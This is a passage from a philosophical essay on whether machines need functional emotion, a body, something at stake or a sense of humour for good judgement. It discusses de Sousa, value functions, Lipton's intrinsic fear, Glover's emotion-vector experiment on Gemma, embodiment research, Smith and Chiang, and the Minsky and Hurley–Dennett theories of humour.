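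De Sousa answered that emotions control which features of a situation stand out, and so limit what a person considers. He compared this to the way perception ignores much of what people know. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after someone has measured them. De Sousa thought that emotions temporarily keep knowledge from influencing people in a similar way. For example, a man frightened by a dog notices the dog and the exits without reviewing what he believes about dogs.

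The insulation may be less important than de Sousa thought. The philosopher Raamy Majeed points out in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?* that an emotion marks things as good or bad, which is enough to draw attention to them, even when the emotion arose from careful thought. Dennett's robot would need some of its background knowledge, such as where the doors are and how hard it is to defuse a bomb. According to Majeed, insulation helps emotions direct attention faster and with less effort, and stops other beliefs from overruling them, but it is also how emotions come to hinder reasoning.

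*Quick and Smart?* (2006) describes a consensus in philosophy and psychology around arguments like de Sousa's. An infinite mind without a body might manage well without emotions, but creatures with poor information, limited attention and limited computing power need them to act in time. On this view, the need for emotion comes from being finite rather than human, so it would also apply to computers, which are all finite.

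The philosopher Madeleine Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, accepts only a small part of this. She distinguishes between working out what situation one is in and working out what matters within it. An empty milk shelf matters to a woman doing her weekly shopping, but stops mattering if there is an earthquake. Once she knows about the earthquake, fear may well help her choose between the door and the space under a table. But Ransom argues that emotion could not have identified the situation for her, because what people feel about a thing depends on the situation they think they are in. A knife is welcome when someone is making supper but frightening in a stranger's hand. Ransom also borrows Darwin's example of soup in a beard, which is disgusting even though neither soup nor a beard is disgusting by itself.

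Ransom has two further reasons for thinking that emotion plays a modest part. Damasio's patients could still produce sensible solutions to moral and practical problems in the laboratory, so they were evidently finding relevant considerations without somatic markers. Emotion also doesn't obviously help with purely theoretical questions, even though these too require people to pick out what is relevant. She concludes that emotion is one shortcut among many and is unlikely to be much use in building generally intelligent machines.

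Her argument about situations seems too quick, because she assumes that a mind must finish recognising the situation before emotion can contribute. The two could develop together. Someone in the supermarket hears a crash, feels a jolt of alarm before she knows what it was, looks round, and either relaxes or becomes properly afraid. The alarm makes her stop thinking about milk and find out what is going on, even though it doesn't identify the earthquake. Ransom considers a similar case, in which a rabbit runs from a hawk, and dismisses it as a reflex too rigid to count as intelligence. That may be right about running, but looking round is not rigid, and a flexible mind would benefit from a quick signal that the situation may have changed.

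The hospital program described earlier had no such signal, and it never faced the frame problem, because its designers had decided in advance which readings were relevant. Perhaps the son's answers made the nurse uneasy before she could say why, but she might equally have learned what to look for. De Sousa gives a good reason to think that a finite mind needs a fast way of choosing what to consider, but not to think that it has to be an emotion.

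### Value functions

Engineers have already built one form of quick evaluation into machines. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Often the reward comes only at the end of a long task, so a value function estimates along the way how much reward will follow from a given state.

The program can learn this estimate by a simple rule. Suppose it moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r on the way. It then updates the value V of the state it has just left:

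V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The part in square brackets is the error, the difference between how good s looks after one more step and the program's earlier estimate. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the program corrects. The number γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts compared with immediate reward.

Suppose a robot assembles a bookcase in ten steps. It receives a reward of 1 if the finished bookcase stands up and 0 if it falls over, and no reward before then. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.1. After two steps the robot is in a state with a value of 0.8, because about eight in ten of the bookcases it has finished from that state have stood up. At the third step it fits a side panel upside down. Only two in ten bookcases with an upside-down panel have stood up, so the new state has a value of 0.2. The error is 0 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

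The robot therefore gets a sign of its bad move seven steps before the bookcase falls over. Following the rule, it lowers the value of the earlier state from 0.8 to 0.74. Many programs also use the error to make the move itself less likely next time. A robot without a value function would have to wait for the final 0 and then count it against all ten moves, nine of which may have been good. It would still identify the bad move eventually, because bookcases with upside-down panels fall more often, but it would need many more attempts.

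The robot has to learn these early warnings from endings. Suppose it had started with a value of 0.5 for every state and that its bookcases with upside-down panels always fell. The first collapse would lower only the value of the last state before the end, to 0.45. After the second collapse that value would be 0.405, and the value of the state before it would slip from 0.5 to 0.495. The bad news travels back one step per collapse, so it would take seven collapses to begin to reach the upside-down panel. (Engineers have quicker versions of the rule, but those also depend on experience.)

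A value function resembles a somatic marker in some ways. The robot learns it from past outcomes and uses it to rate an option as good or bad without first tracing all the consequences. But the function only produces a number, which, unlike an emotion, doesn't interrupt what the robot is doing, direct its attention or fade.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, made this comparison in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever described a man, much like Elliot, who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. Patel asked what corresponds to emotion in machine learning. Sutskever answered that it should be "some kind of a value function thing", but that no analogy was very good, because value functions did not play a prominent role in current practice. He explained that developers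 typically let a model produce an entire solution, grade it, and use the grade to train every step.

Sutskever speculated that evolution has hardwired emotions that adjust the human value function, and that people may need this to act effectively. He thought emotions work in so many situations because they are simple. Simple things also go wrong, and his example was hunger, if it counts as an emotion, which guides people badly when food is everywhere. He was unsure whether a model could pick up something equivalent from the huge quantity of human text that developers first train it on.

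Later in the interview he weakened the case for necessity by saying that a developer can do anything a value function can do without using one, only more slowly. A chess program that learns from final results alone will eventually discover that losing its queen is bad. If that is also true of emotion, then emotion saves time but adds no new ability. Simon's deadlines limit this concession, because a robot on a cliff path cannot learn by falling a million times, as a chess program can by losing a million games.

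### Fear as a number

In 2016, Zachary Lipton and colleagues addressed a version of the cliff problem in learning systems that use neural networks. Such a system learns that an action is catastrophic and avoids it. Because it no longer visits the dangerous states, newer experience gradually overwrites what it learned about them, and it makes the same mistake again.

Lipton and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how likely a state was to lead to catastrophe within a few steps. They called this "intrinsic fear" and subtracted it from the target that the main learner was trying to match:

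target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λd(s′)

Here Q(s′, a′) estimates the future reward from taking action a′ in the next state, and "max" takes the value for the best action. The danger estimate d(s′) runs from 0 to 1, and λ is its weight. Suppose a path along the cliff edge is worth 10 points with a danger of 0.9, a path further inland is worth 6 points with a danger of 0.05, and λ is 8. With no immediate reward and γ at 1, the cliff path's target is 10 − 8 × 0.9 = 2.8, and the inland path's is 6 − 8 × 0.05 = 5.6, so the learner comes to prefer the inland path. In simple games, this danger penalty reduced the number of catastrophes.

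This is closer to functional fear than a plain value function is, because the learner records danger separately from reward and becomes more cautious. But the designers decided what counted as a catastrophe, so the method could not help the learner recognise a new kind. Like human fear, the method can also make a learner too cautious. If λ is set too high, the learner will avoid places where it would have done well, much like the healthy players in Shiv's coin game who stopped investing after a loss.

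### Giving a model its emotions back

Damasio also claims that a person may know which option is bad and still choose it unless the knowledge comes with some emotional force. Jared Glover of CapSen Robotics tested a version of this claim on a language model in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026). He credits an instance of Anthropic's AI model Claude with helping to design, analyse and write up the experiments.

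Glover used Gemma 3 1B-IT, a small Google model with about a billion parameters. While the model read about an experience, he recorded the part of its internal activity associated with emotion and made an emotion vector from it. Later, when the model was given a similar situation, he added the vector back into its activity. He called this an "echo". In one experiment, the model had to choose between two paths. Earlier travellers on the blue path had suffered injuries and delays, while those on the red path had arrived safely. The model already tended to choose blue and whichever path the prompt mentioned first, so it had to overcome both tendencies. Glover collected 40 valid answers in each of four conditions.

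| What the model had | Chose the good path |
|---|---|
| No memory of earlier journeys | 20% |
| The echo alone | 22% |
| A written description alone | 52% |
| The description and the echo | 80% |

Glover compares the model that had only the description to Damasio's patients, who knew but did not feel. The echo had no effect on its own but helped when the model also had the facts. A difference as large as that between 52 and 80 per cent would not easily arise by chance in groups of 40.

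The details make the comparison with Damasio's patients less convincing. Half of the answers came from prompts that mentioned the blue path first. On those prompts, the model chose well 10 per cent of the time with the description alone and 70 per cent with the echo added. Judging from the totals, when the red path came first, it chose well about 95 per cent of the time with the description alone and about 90 per cent with both. All of the improvement therefore came from prompts that mentioned the blue path first. With only the description, the model behaved less like Elliot than like someone who usually picks the first option.

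Glover also does not report testing a vector of the same strength that was unrelated to emotion. Any vector that strong might have disrupted the model's habit and let it use what it had read. The echo alone didn't help, but that doesn't rule this out, because without the description the model had nothing to use. Glover chose the echo's strength after trying a range of settings and finding one at which good choices rose sharply. At that strength, about half the model's responses turned into unrelated stories, and he counted only the valid ones. He also tested only one very small model, on a single choice between two paths rather than the hundred cards of the Iowa Gambling Task.

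In another experiment, the model continued stories set in places that resembled, to varying degrees, a district where bad things had happened. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how threatening each continuation was without being told which condition had produced it. This time the echo alone made the continuations fit the danger of the setting better, but a written description worked better than the echo, and adding the echo to the description brought no further gain. So the evidence that a language model needs an emotional signal to act on information it already has is limited to one order of one choice. The pilot study is interesting, and the next step would be to repeat it on a larger model with an unrelated vector for comparison.

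### What AI systems can do without anyone adding emotion

These arguments support the view that a finite system with several goals must be able to decide what to deal with first, judge whether things are going well before they end, and stop what it is doing when something urgent comes up. They don't show that one mechanism has to do all three, as fear seems to in people, or that the system has to feel anything. Simon left feelings out of his theory without damaging it, and the bookcase robot's −0.6 works whether or not the robot has feelings.

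Current AI systems might seem to refute even the more modest version. Bakshi accepts that language models now match or approach human performance on many benchmarks. In one study he cites, GPT-4 did better than adults at tracking beliefs about other people's beliefs, nested up to six levels deep. If these systems have nothing that does the work of emotion, a machine can evidently become quite capable without it, at least at problems that fit into a written test.

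Benchmark results are weaker evidence about judgement. Bakshi himself argues that high scores do not show that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because the tests don't cover all of them. He also cites research in which models did substantially worse at working out what people believe when the questions were rephrased. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that a model might do brilliantly on hard tests and yet fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. Newer models may no longer have this fault, but Elliot's case raises the same general worry, because his test scores were excellent and his judgement was poor.

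The high scores count against the need for functional emotion only if the systems that earned them have none, and the lack of a component labelled "fear" doesn't show that. Sloman and Croucher expected such states to emerge without anyone designing them. Language models also learn from writing by people whose emotions shaped what they noticed and chose, and researchers have measured emotion vectors inside these models. If those vectors help a model set priorities or abandon a hopeless approach, its scores are partly due to functional emotion.

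A better test would follow the logic of the lesion studies. Researchers could suppress the emotion-like states in one copy of a capable model, suppress unrelated states of the same strength in a second copy, and give both copies long tasks with competing goals, deadlines and no clear instructions. If the first copy did as well as the second, the claim that capability depends on those states would be seriously weakened. If the first copy could still answer exam questions but spent hours on a minor decision, such as how to organize files, there would be much better evidence for Simon's and Damasio's views than there is now.

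## Does judgement require a body and something at stake?

Simon and Sutskever looked for the missing ingredient inside the machine. Other critics think no internal mechanism would be enough for a machine with no body and nothing to lose. They make three claims that are easily confused. The first is that words and pictures mean nothing to a system that has never sensed or handled the things they stand for. The second is that judgement depends on the constant regulation of a body. The third is that nobody judges well without caring how things turn out. Any of these could be true without the others. For instance, a robot vacuum cleaner senses the floor and acts on it but presumably doesn't care whether the carpet is clean.

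### Sensing and acting

Descartes thought that a machine could never cope with the endless variety of situations people face, and that this showed the need for an immaterial soul. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), proposed almost the opposite, that people differ from machines because they have "an involved, self-moving, material body". He noticed that computers did best at logic, which people had thought uniquely human, and worst at abilities people share with animals, such as recognising patterns.

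Dreyfus argued that people recognise things by starting with the whole and filling in the details. Someone who sees a hazy film on an apple takes it for dust if he thinks the apple is wax, and for moisture if he thinks it is fresh. Someone who reaches for water and gets a mouthful of milk tastes neither at first. Once he guesses that it is milk, he can tell whether it is fresh or sour, and he tries "milk" before "petrol" because he is in the middle of a meal. Computers at the time had to build the whole from separate details, and Dreyfus thought this would require an unmanageable amount of calculation.

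He then drew on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that these expectations belong to the body. To feel that a cloth is silk, people must move their hands in a certain way and expect a certain sensation. The skill also carries over between parts of the body, so people can recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or just a look, without comparing lists of features. Dreyfus concluded that all intelligent behaviour depends on bodily skills like these. He thought that giving a digital computer wheels and a mechanical arm would not help, because it would still have to calculate every movement from separate facts. But he allowed that engineers might succeed with components sufficiently like those of a human being.

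Dreyfus's most striking example was speech. People hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on what they expect the speaker to mean. Dreyfus wrote that nobody knew how to begin building a machine that could take dictation from anyone, and that further progress was unlikely. Ordinary phones now do it. He seems to have been right that recognising speech depends on context, since the software uses the surrounding words to interpret each sound. But he seems to have been wrong that it takes a body, because the software learned from recordings and text.

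Recordings, text and photographs can teach a machine so much because people with bodies made them. People have written that wet floors are slippery and that a glass pushed off a table will probably break, and a system that learns to predict the next word picks up a good deal of this without having a body. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) makes the same observation as a criticism in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, saying that language models get the world "on a silver platter". She is right that they didn't acquire this knowledge through their own experience, but if the material contains what they need, they can rely on the experience of people with bodies and don't need bodies themselves.

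Text may not record everything people know. People rarely write down physical skills, such as how firmly to grip an egg, and models have done badly at tasks of that kind. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) collects the results of several tests. In EmbodiedEval, the best model completed 25 per cent of a set of tasks that included navigating and handling objects, while people completed 97 per cent. In EmbodiedBench, models were good at high-level tasks and poor at low-level ones, and the best averaged 28.9 per cent. The best model in both tests was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the scores show a weakness of that generation rather than a fixed limit.

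DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study, and became stronger than any human player. It shows that a machine without a body can be extremely capable at something. But a board game is a very small world whose rules the designers supply in full, so AlphaZero doesn't show that such a machine could run a hospital.

The Irish writer Christopher Nolan is also a human counterexample. He was born with cerebral palsy and could control little more than his head and eyes. He typed with a pointer strapped to his forehead while his mother steadied his head, and in 1987 he won the Whitbread Book of the Year award. He had never acquired most of the motor skills that Dreyfus described. Dreyfus could reply that Nolan still had sensation, and a brain that evolved to move a body. That is true, but the claim would then be that judgement depends on something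 in the brain that moving around usually helps to develop, and a machine might get the equivalent in another way.

### Regulation from within

In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh, Damasio and two colleagues (2025) argue that this debate has concentrated on external embodiment, which is interaction with the world through limbs and sensors, when it should have concentrated on internal embodiment, which is a system's lasting model and regulation of its own internal state. (A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text.) The journal *Neuron* published a version of the paper on 1 April 2026, according to McNulty (2026) in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*.

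In people, internal embodiment includes homeostasis, which keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within the range needed to survive. Kadambi and colleagues argue that signals from inside the body are therefore a different kind of data from sights and sounds. A person can tolerate a wide range of views but only a narrow range of body temperatures. These signals also affect what people notice and remember. When a dinner guest asks where the salt is, the person nearest to it understands that this is a request, knows where their own hand is and gets ready to pass the salt. Kadambi and colleagues think that a model does nothing comparable, since it has no needs to regulate and no body to locate.

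Their main evidence comes from point-light displays, in which about a dozen dots mark the joints of a moving person. People see a human figure at once. Gemini 2.0, a Google model, described such a picture as a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better, but failed when the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees.

The same team built a larger test from 228 recordings of real movement, 158 showing one person and 70 showing two people interacting. The models saw a few frames and had to choose the right description from three. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose correctly about 41 per cent of the time in both sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 29 per cent with one person and 41 per cent with two. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Human viewers scored about 93 per cent, but only two were tested. Models also have trouble drawing such figures. *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) reports that more than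 90 per cent of 53 models could not draw even a basic human figure out of dots.

These failures are real, but they probably have little to do with internal embodiment. The models in the larger test saw eight consecutive frames, each only 128 pixels square. At thirty frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second of someone sweeping a floor. Kadambi and colleagues accept that so few frames may not contain enough information and suggest ordinary engineering remedies, such as better memory for movement and training on stick figures. The improvement between versions of Gemini also suggests that internal embodiment was not the main problem, because Gemini did not gain a body in between. Kadambi and colleagues expect further training to remove many of these weaknesses, and they say that existing benchmarks test only external embodiment.

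Newborns also pose a problem for the theory. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, a press release about the *Neuron* paper, says that people pass the dot test because of a lifetime of bodily experience, but also that newborns can pass it. In a 2008 experiment that the researchers cite, Francesca Simion and colleagues found that two-day-old babies preferred dots that moved like a walking hen to dots that moved at random. The babies can't have learned this from walking. Evolution may have built in a sensitivity to living movement, which would be a reason to build the same sensitivity into a machine. That needn't involve hunger or fatigue.

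"Internal embodiment" covers both the brain's model of where its own limbs are and the regulation of internal states such as blood sugar. The model of the limbs might well help someone recognise a walker, but regulating blood sugar probably wouldn't. Yet the researchers rely on regulation when they turn from perception to safety.

### A brake on overconfidence

Marco Iacoboni, one of the paper's senior authors, told UCLA Health that an AI system without internal costs "has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors", resist manipulation or behave consistently. Akila Kadambi called the human body a kind of built-in safety system, which registers when a person is uncertain, exhausted or in danger. The researchers propose giving AI systems lasting signals that track states such as uncertainty, confidence and processing load, and that restrain what the systems do. They do not want engineers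 to copy human biology. Such signals might lead a model to express uncertainty or request more information instead of guessing.

This proposal is sensible, but most of its benefit comes from tracking uncertainty, and the body adds little to the argument. A laptop already has a simple form of homeostasis, since it measures its own temperature and slows its processor when it gets too hot, but this doesn't make a chatbot running on it any less overconfident. An internal signal can restrain overconfidence only if it responds to the chance of being wrong, and such a signal would be useful whether or not it resembled anything in a body. Researchers can directly measure how overconfident current models are.

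Bodily feelings are also an unreliable check on human judgement. A gambler on a winning streak feels wonderful even when he should stop. In Shiv's coin game, the healthy players' reactions to losing made them cautious at the wrong time. Fatigue might lead a doctor to stop and ask a colleague, but it might equally lead her to accept the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

People who have lost much of their bodily feedback provide a more direct test. In 2001 the psychologists North and O'Carroll gave the Iowa Gambling Task to people with injuries high in the spinal cord, which carries many of the signals from the body to the brain. The injured participants played about as well as healthy people. This is evidence against the idea that choosing well requires moment-to-moment feedback from the body, but it doesn't refute it. Some signals from the internal organs travel by the vagus nerve, which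 bypasses the spinal cord, and the participants had years of normal feedback before their injuries. Damasio's "as if" loop could also explain the result, since it lets the brain simulate a bodily change without the change taking place. But if a brain can simulate the body's contribution, a machine could presumably do so too.

### Giving a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland complained in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that computers "don't give a damn". He would have made the same complaint about a machine with sensors, limbs and a well-regulated interior. The lecture notes in Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* set out his reasoning.

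Haugeland thought that people cannot understand a text piece by piece. "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" makes sense only to a reader who knows why people put wet coats in bathtubs. Other texts also require a sense of self. Haugeland described how a dog frightened a friend's pet rat, which ran up the leg of her jeans. She had to take them down in public, "very sheepishly", to get it out. German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting stupidity and others bashfulness. He argued that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was, and that this requires having a self to be embarrassed about.

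Haugeland's claim has failed as a prediction. A language model can now choose the bashful word and explain why, because it has learned from many stories about embarrassed people. By his own standard, a reader understands a text if reading it enables them to answer the questions that competent people could answer after reading it. A machine can meet that standard for the story of the rat without, as far as anyone can tell, ever having been embarrassed. His complaint that computers don't give a damn may still be true, but it matters less for reading than he thought.

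It might matter more for judgement. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed Haugeland's complaint in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk on the same theme, he separates two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the calculating ability at which computers excel. Judgement is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and suited to the situation. Because it includes a moral commitment, Smith's "judgement" demands more than deciding well when rules give no answer.

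In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith explained what he thought reckoning leaves out. If a cup of coffee on his desk seemed to jump two inches into the air, he would suspect that he had blinked, that somebody had knocked the desk or that there was an earthquake. He would treat the impossible sight as a sign of his own mistake and try to correct it, perhaps by giving up the categories he had been using. Smith thought this requires a system to answer to the world itself and not just to its inputs. The system must also care about the difference, which in his view means that it faces real threats.

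A body doesn't guarantee any of this. Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes Smith's example of a computer that has to copy a file to a USB stick. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer is in direct physical contact with the new stick but copies the file to it anyway, because it cannot tell the stick its owner meant from whichever one is in the slot. A programmer could make it check the serial number, but then the programmer would be the one who had worried about using the right stick. Smith made a similar point about childcare, that a child left in charge may let something terrible happen and then protest that she did everything she was told.

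The hospital program that sent the old woman to the end of the queue closely fits Smith's description of reckoning, because it could not check whether its measure was appropriate. A machine that could detect when its categories had failed would have an important part of judgement, and researchers could test for that ability without first finding out whether the machine cared about anything.

They would need a test like this, because otherwise the distinction between reckoning and judgement is too easy to defend. Mitchell counts gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code and predictions of protein structure as reckoning, perhaps rightly. But if anything a machine does well becomes reckoning once it has done it, nothing a machine achieves could ever count as judgement. Keer, who admires the book, found it hard to tell when Smith was sketching a definite mechanism and when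 he was leaving room for a future theory. That seems fair, especially about caring, because Smith says what caring would achieve but not how anyone would build or recognise it.

### Whose stakes?

Smith's demand that the system face real threats also needs qualifying, because people often want a decision-maker to have nothing at stake. A judge is expected to stand aside from a case involving a company whose shares she owns. She should care very much about reaching the right verdict, but not because it will make her richer. Smith would have agreed, and Mitchell quotes his phrase "dispassionate passion" for this combination of fairness and concern. But a threat to the decision-maker creates the wrong kind of concern. If the hospital program feared running out of power, it would have something at stake, but its fear would not help the old woman.

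Having something to lose does not reliably make people careful, either. A New York lawyer who commented on Mitchell's essay complained about law firms that use AI for work requiring judgement, and about attorneys who don't check the cases it cites, some of which turn out not to exist. This is one of the dangers Smith feared most. Those attorneys had bodies and consciences, and their careers were at risk, but they still didn't check the cases.

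In *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2026) ties caring to the body more closely than Smith did. He holds that a program without a body could have no desires or emotions. Desperation, for example, is inseparable from a flood of stress hormones such as cortisol, and having a conscience means still feeling a trace of having once been sick with guilt. Before taking machine consciousness seriously, he would want engineers to build an agent that survives as well as a lizard, then one that handles new situations as well as a mouse, and so on through wolves and chimpanzees. Even then, he thinks the engineers would be a long way from building a machine that could express its thoughts in sentences.

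Chiang allows that the body could be virtual, which creates a problem for his argument. In place of cortisol, a virtual lizard has at most a number in a computer's memory that has the same effects, such as making the lizard more alert and less interested in food. If that is enough for desperation, then desperation depends on a state's effects, and it is unclear why a program would need simulated legs and a tail to have such a state. If it isn't enough, a virtual body can't make a program capable of desperation. He could reply that only a creature with a body has anything to be desperate about, but a program can have goals and deadlines without a body.

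He also compares a chatbot to a fictional character. A language model can write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan without bringing either back to life, and Chiang sees no important difference when one of the characters is a helpful assistant. *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness*, a reply from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, objects that describing a system's mechanics cannot show that it feels nothing, since a brain can be described that way too. This dispute is about whether a chatbot feels emotion, and sound judgement may not depend on that. A fictional doctor feels no concern for her patients, but her diagnosis may still be right if the author knows enough medicine.

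Chiang accepts that machines without experience may be useful tools. He makes an exception of moral reasoning, which he says depends on an emotional response formed over a lifetime of making decisions, seeing how they affected others, and living with what others decided. Without that history, he thinks, a model can only rephrase the moral reasoning in its training data. Elliot's skill with moral dilemmas after his operation doesn't refute this, because he had such a history. (Chiang also objects that people hand decisions to a machine to avoid responsibility for them, which would be a fair objection even if the machine's decisions were excellent.)

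The history Chiang describes involves finding out that one has done harm and remembering it. Only the remembering, which guilt may prompt, obviously involves feeling. A machine could learn from the results of its decisions without feeling guilty, as the bookcase robot did, provided that someone told it the results. The hospital program would have learned that the old woman survived the night and counted its ranking as a success. It could have learned from what happened when her son took her home only if somebody had recorded that too.

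## What would the ability to laugh at oneself add to a mind?

The hospital program could not detect its mistake about the old woman unless somebody told it. People often notice their own mistakes, and sometimes laugh when they do. Several theorists think this laughter is part of how a mind corrects itself. If they are right, a machine with no sense of humour might lack something useful for judgement.

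### Jokes as warnings

Minsky's *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (1980), published six years before *The Society of Mind*, began a theory of this kind with a joke that had puzzled Freud. A man buys a cake in a pastry shop, then brings it back and asks for a glass of liqueur instead. He drinks it and heads for the door. When the owner asks him to pay for the liqueur, the man says he gave the cake in exchange. The owner replies that he didn't pay for the cake either. "But I hadn't eaten it," says the man.

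Each of his answers sounds reasonable. People who exchange one thing for another don't also have to pay for it, and people who return a cake untouched don't pay for the cake. But he can't rely on both rules, because a cake he never paid for wasn't his to exchange. Minsky thought that listeners follow the story by matching each pair of sentences to a pattern of reasoning that has worked for them before, and that something goes wrong along the way, though he left open where. Each listener has to form their own theory of what went wrong and find a way to avoid the same confusion in future.

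Minsky believed that common-sense reasoning is full of such traps and that nobody can fix it by changing its general rules. A child may notice that ten is nearly eleven, that eleven is nearly twelve, and so on, and conclude that ten is nearly a hundred. The rule that things near the same thing are near each other is too useful to abandon, so the child learns not to apply it too many times in a row. Minsky called a learned exception like this a censor. He took the word from Freud, who thought censors in the mind suppress forbidden wishes and jokes get past them. Minsky's censors also suppress bad reasoning, and he guessed that a person might accumulate millions of them.

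A crude censor suppresses a bad thought after it occurs, while a better one learns which thoughts usually lead to it and steers the mind away in time. To show how this could work, Minsky imagined a mind in which an A-brain deals with the world and a B-brain watches the A-brain. The B-brain can recognise that the A-brain is confused or repeating itself without understanding what the A-brain is thinking about. A good B-brain might have interrupted Elliot when he spent an afternoon on his filing.

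On this theory, laughter helps censors learn. It is distracting enough to stop people from following a ridiculous thought, but it also keeps the thought in focus long enough for a censor to record it. That would explain why a joke is less funny the second time. Minsky admitted that people don't tire so easily of jokes about sex, and suggested that the censors for that subject learn slowly. He had some reason to think that certain memories change more slowly than others, but the suggestion still looks ad hoc.

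### Mirth as a bribe

Minsky speculated that laughter began as a signal to make someone else stop doing something dangerous or silly, and that people later turned it on themselves. In *Inside Jokes* (2011), Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams think instead that people laughed at themselves first. Dennett found this counterintuitive even after Hurley had convinced him, according to *In Memoriam*, Amir's tribute to Dennett (2025).

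Their theory starts with a mind that has to act before it has all the facts, so it fills the gaps with guesses. Most are good enough, but any bad ones it doesn't catch stay in memory and spoil later reasoning. Checking the guesses is hard work and uses the same resources as the thinking being checked. "The only way it gets done is if it's fun," Dennett says in Tufts Now's *Everyone's a Comedian*. The brain therefore had to evolve a reward for checking, and that reward is mirth, the pleasure of getting a joke, which people can feel without laughing aloud.

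The theory sets five conditions for humour. Greengross and Mankoff (2012), in *Inside "Inside Jokes"*, a long review by an anthropologist and the cartoon editor of *The New Yorker*, illustrate it with a line by the comedian Steven Wright: "Some people are afraid of heights. Not me, I'm afraid of widths." Step by step, it works like this:

1. A belief is active in the listener's mind, in this case that "heights" means high places.
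2. The belief got there covertly. Wright didn't state it, and the listener didn't notice choosing one meaning over another.
3. The listener takes it to be true.
4. The listener then finds that it is false. There is no such place as a width, so "heights" must have meant one of the three dimensions.
5. The discovery brings no strong unpleasant emotion, because nothing depended on the mistake.

In another of the book's jokes, a man wonders why a Frisbee is getting bigger, and then it hits him. The fifth condition implies that his friends would find this funnier than he does.

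In the simplest case, a person laughs at her own mistake without anyone telling a joke, as when she hunts all over the house for her sunglasses and then finds them on top of her head. *The Hurley Model of Humor* explains that once people can also work out what others believe, they can enjoy other people's mistakes in the same way.

Under this theory, a machine would have to do much more than write puns or distinguish jokes from other sentences. It would have to make quick guesses, treat them as true without marking them as guesses, catch some of the false ones, and receive some reward for catching them. Dennett's broader claim, as quoted by Amir, is that emotion is "the control system of cognition", because what people think about next depends on their emotional state. Simon and de Sousa held similar views, and here too a functional emotion would be enough.

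### Mistakes that nobody laughs at

Greengross and Mankoff think that the theory explains jokes with a set-up and a punch line very well, and most other humour less well. One of their objections is that people often uncover a false assumption without finding it funny. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say at once that the ball costs ten cents. The right answer is five cents, and people who learn this do not usually laugh. Hurley, Dennett and Adams might reply that these people are too annoyed at falling for a trick, so the fifth condition isn't met. That reply doesn't work for another example, a crossword clue that reads "Pop Star". Solvers think of singers until they see that the answer is "nova", a star that suddenly flares up. They are pleased and have nothing to be annoyed about, but they are more likely to say "aha" than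 to laugh.

People also find things funny when they have no false belief to correct. They laugh at an episode of *Seinfeld* they know by heart, and many are amused when somebody says "nice weather" in the rain. Greengross and Mankoff also mention the psychologist Robert Provine, who recorded what students laughed at in ordinary conversation and found it was mostly remarks like "I'll see you guys later". Those cases are weaker evidence against a theory of mirth, because the students may have laughed only to be friendly.

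Two of their criticisms matter more for machines. The first is that people feel only weak mirth, and often none, on finding the lost sunglasses, which is a problem for a theory in which laughing at one's own errors came first and the pleasure of it drove the evolution of humour. The second is that humour mostly corrects trivial or fictional mistakes, while people deal with serious ones by other means and without amusement. A pilot who notices that he has misread the altimeter can climb without finding the mistake funny. If people already make their most important corrections without mirth, a machine could presumably do the same.

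In *Does Evolution Have A Sense of Humor?*, the philosopher Whitley Kaufman argues that the theory is too intellectual and can't explain slapstick, or dirty and ethnic jokes, which he says are the two most popular kinds. He also complains that it is hard to refute. Hurley, Dennett and Adams claim only to have found the original function of humour and allow that people have since put it to other uses. They can therefore dismiss any counterexample as a later use, and nobody can go back and observe the first jokes. Writing in HuffPost, the three rejected similar complaints as methodologically conservative or unimaginative. Hurley told Tufts Now that psychologists could test the details of the mechanism. Even if they can, showing that the brain enjoys catching a false belief would not show that people who enjoy it more make fewer mistakes, which is what someone deciding whether to build mirth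 into a machine would want to know.

Elliot, who kept his wit but lost his judgement, gives some reason for doubt.

### Laughing at oneself

Philosophers have described at least three things a mind might laugh at in itself besides simple factual errors: its past, its habits and its purposes.

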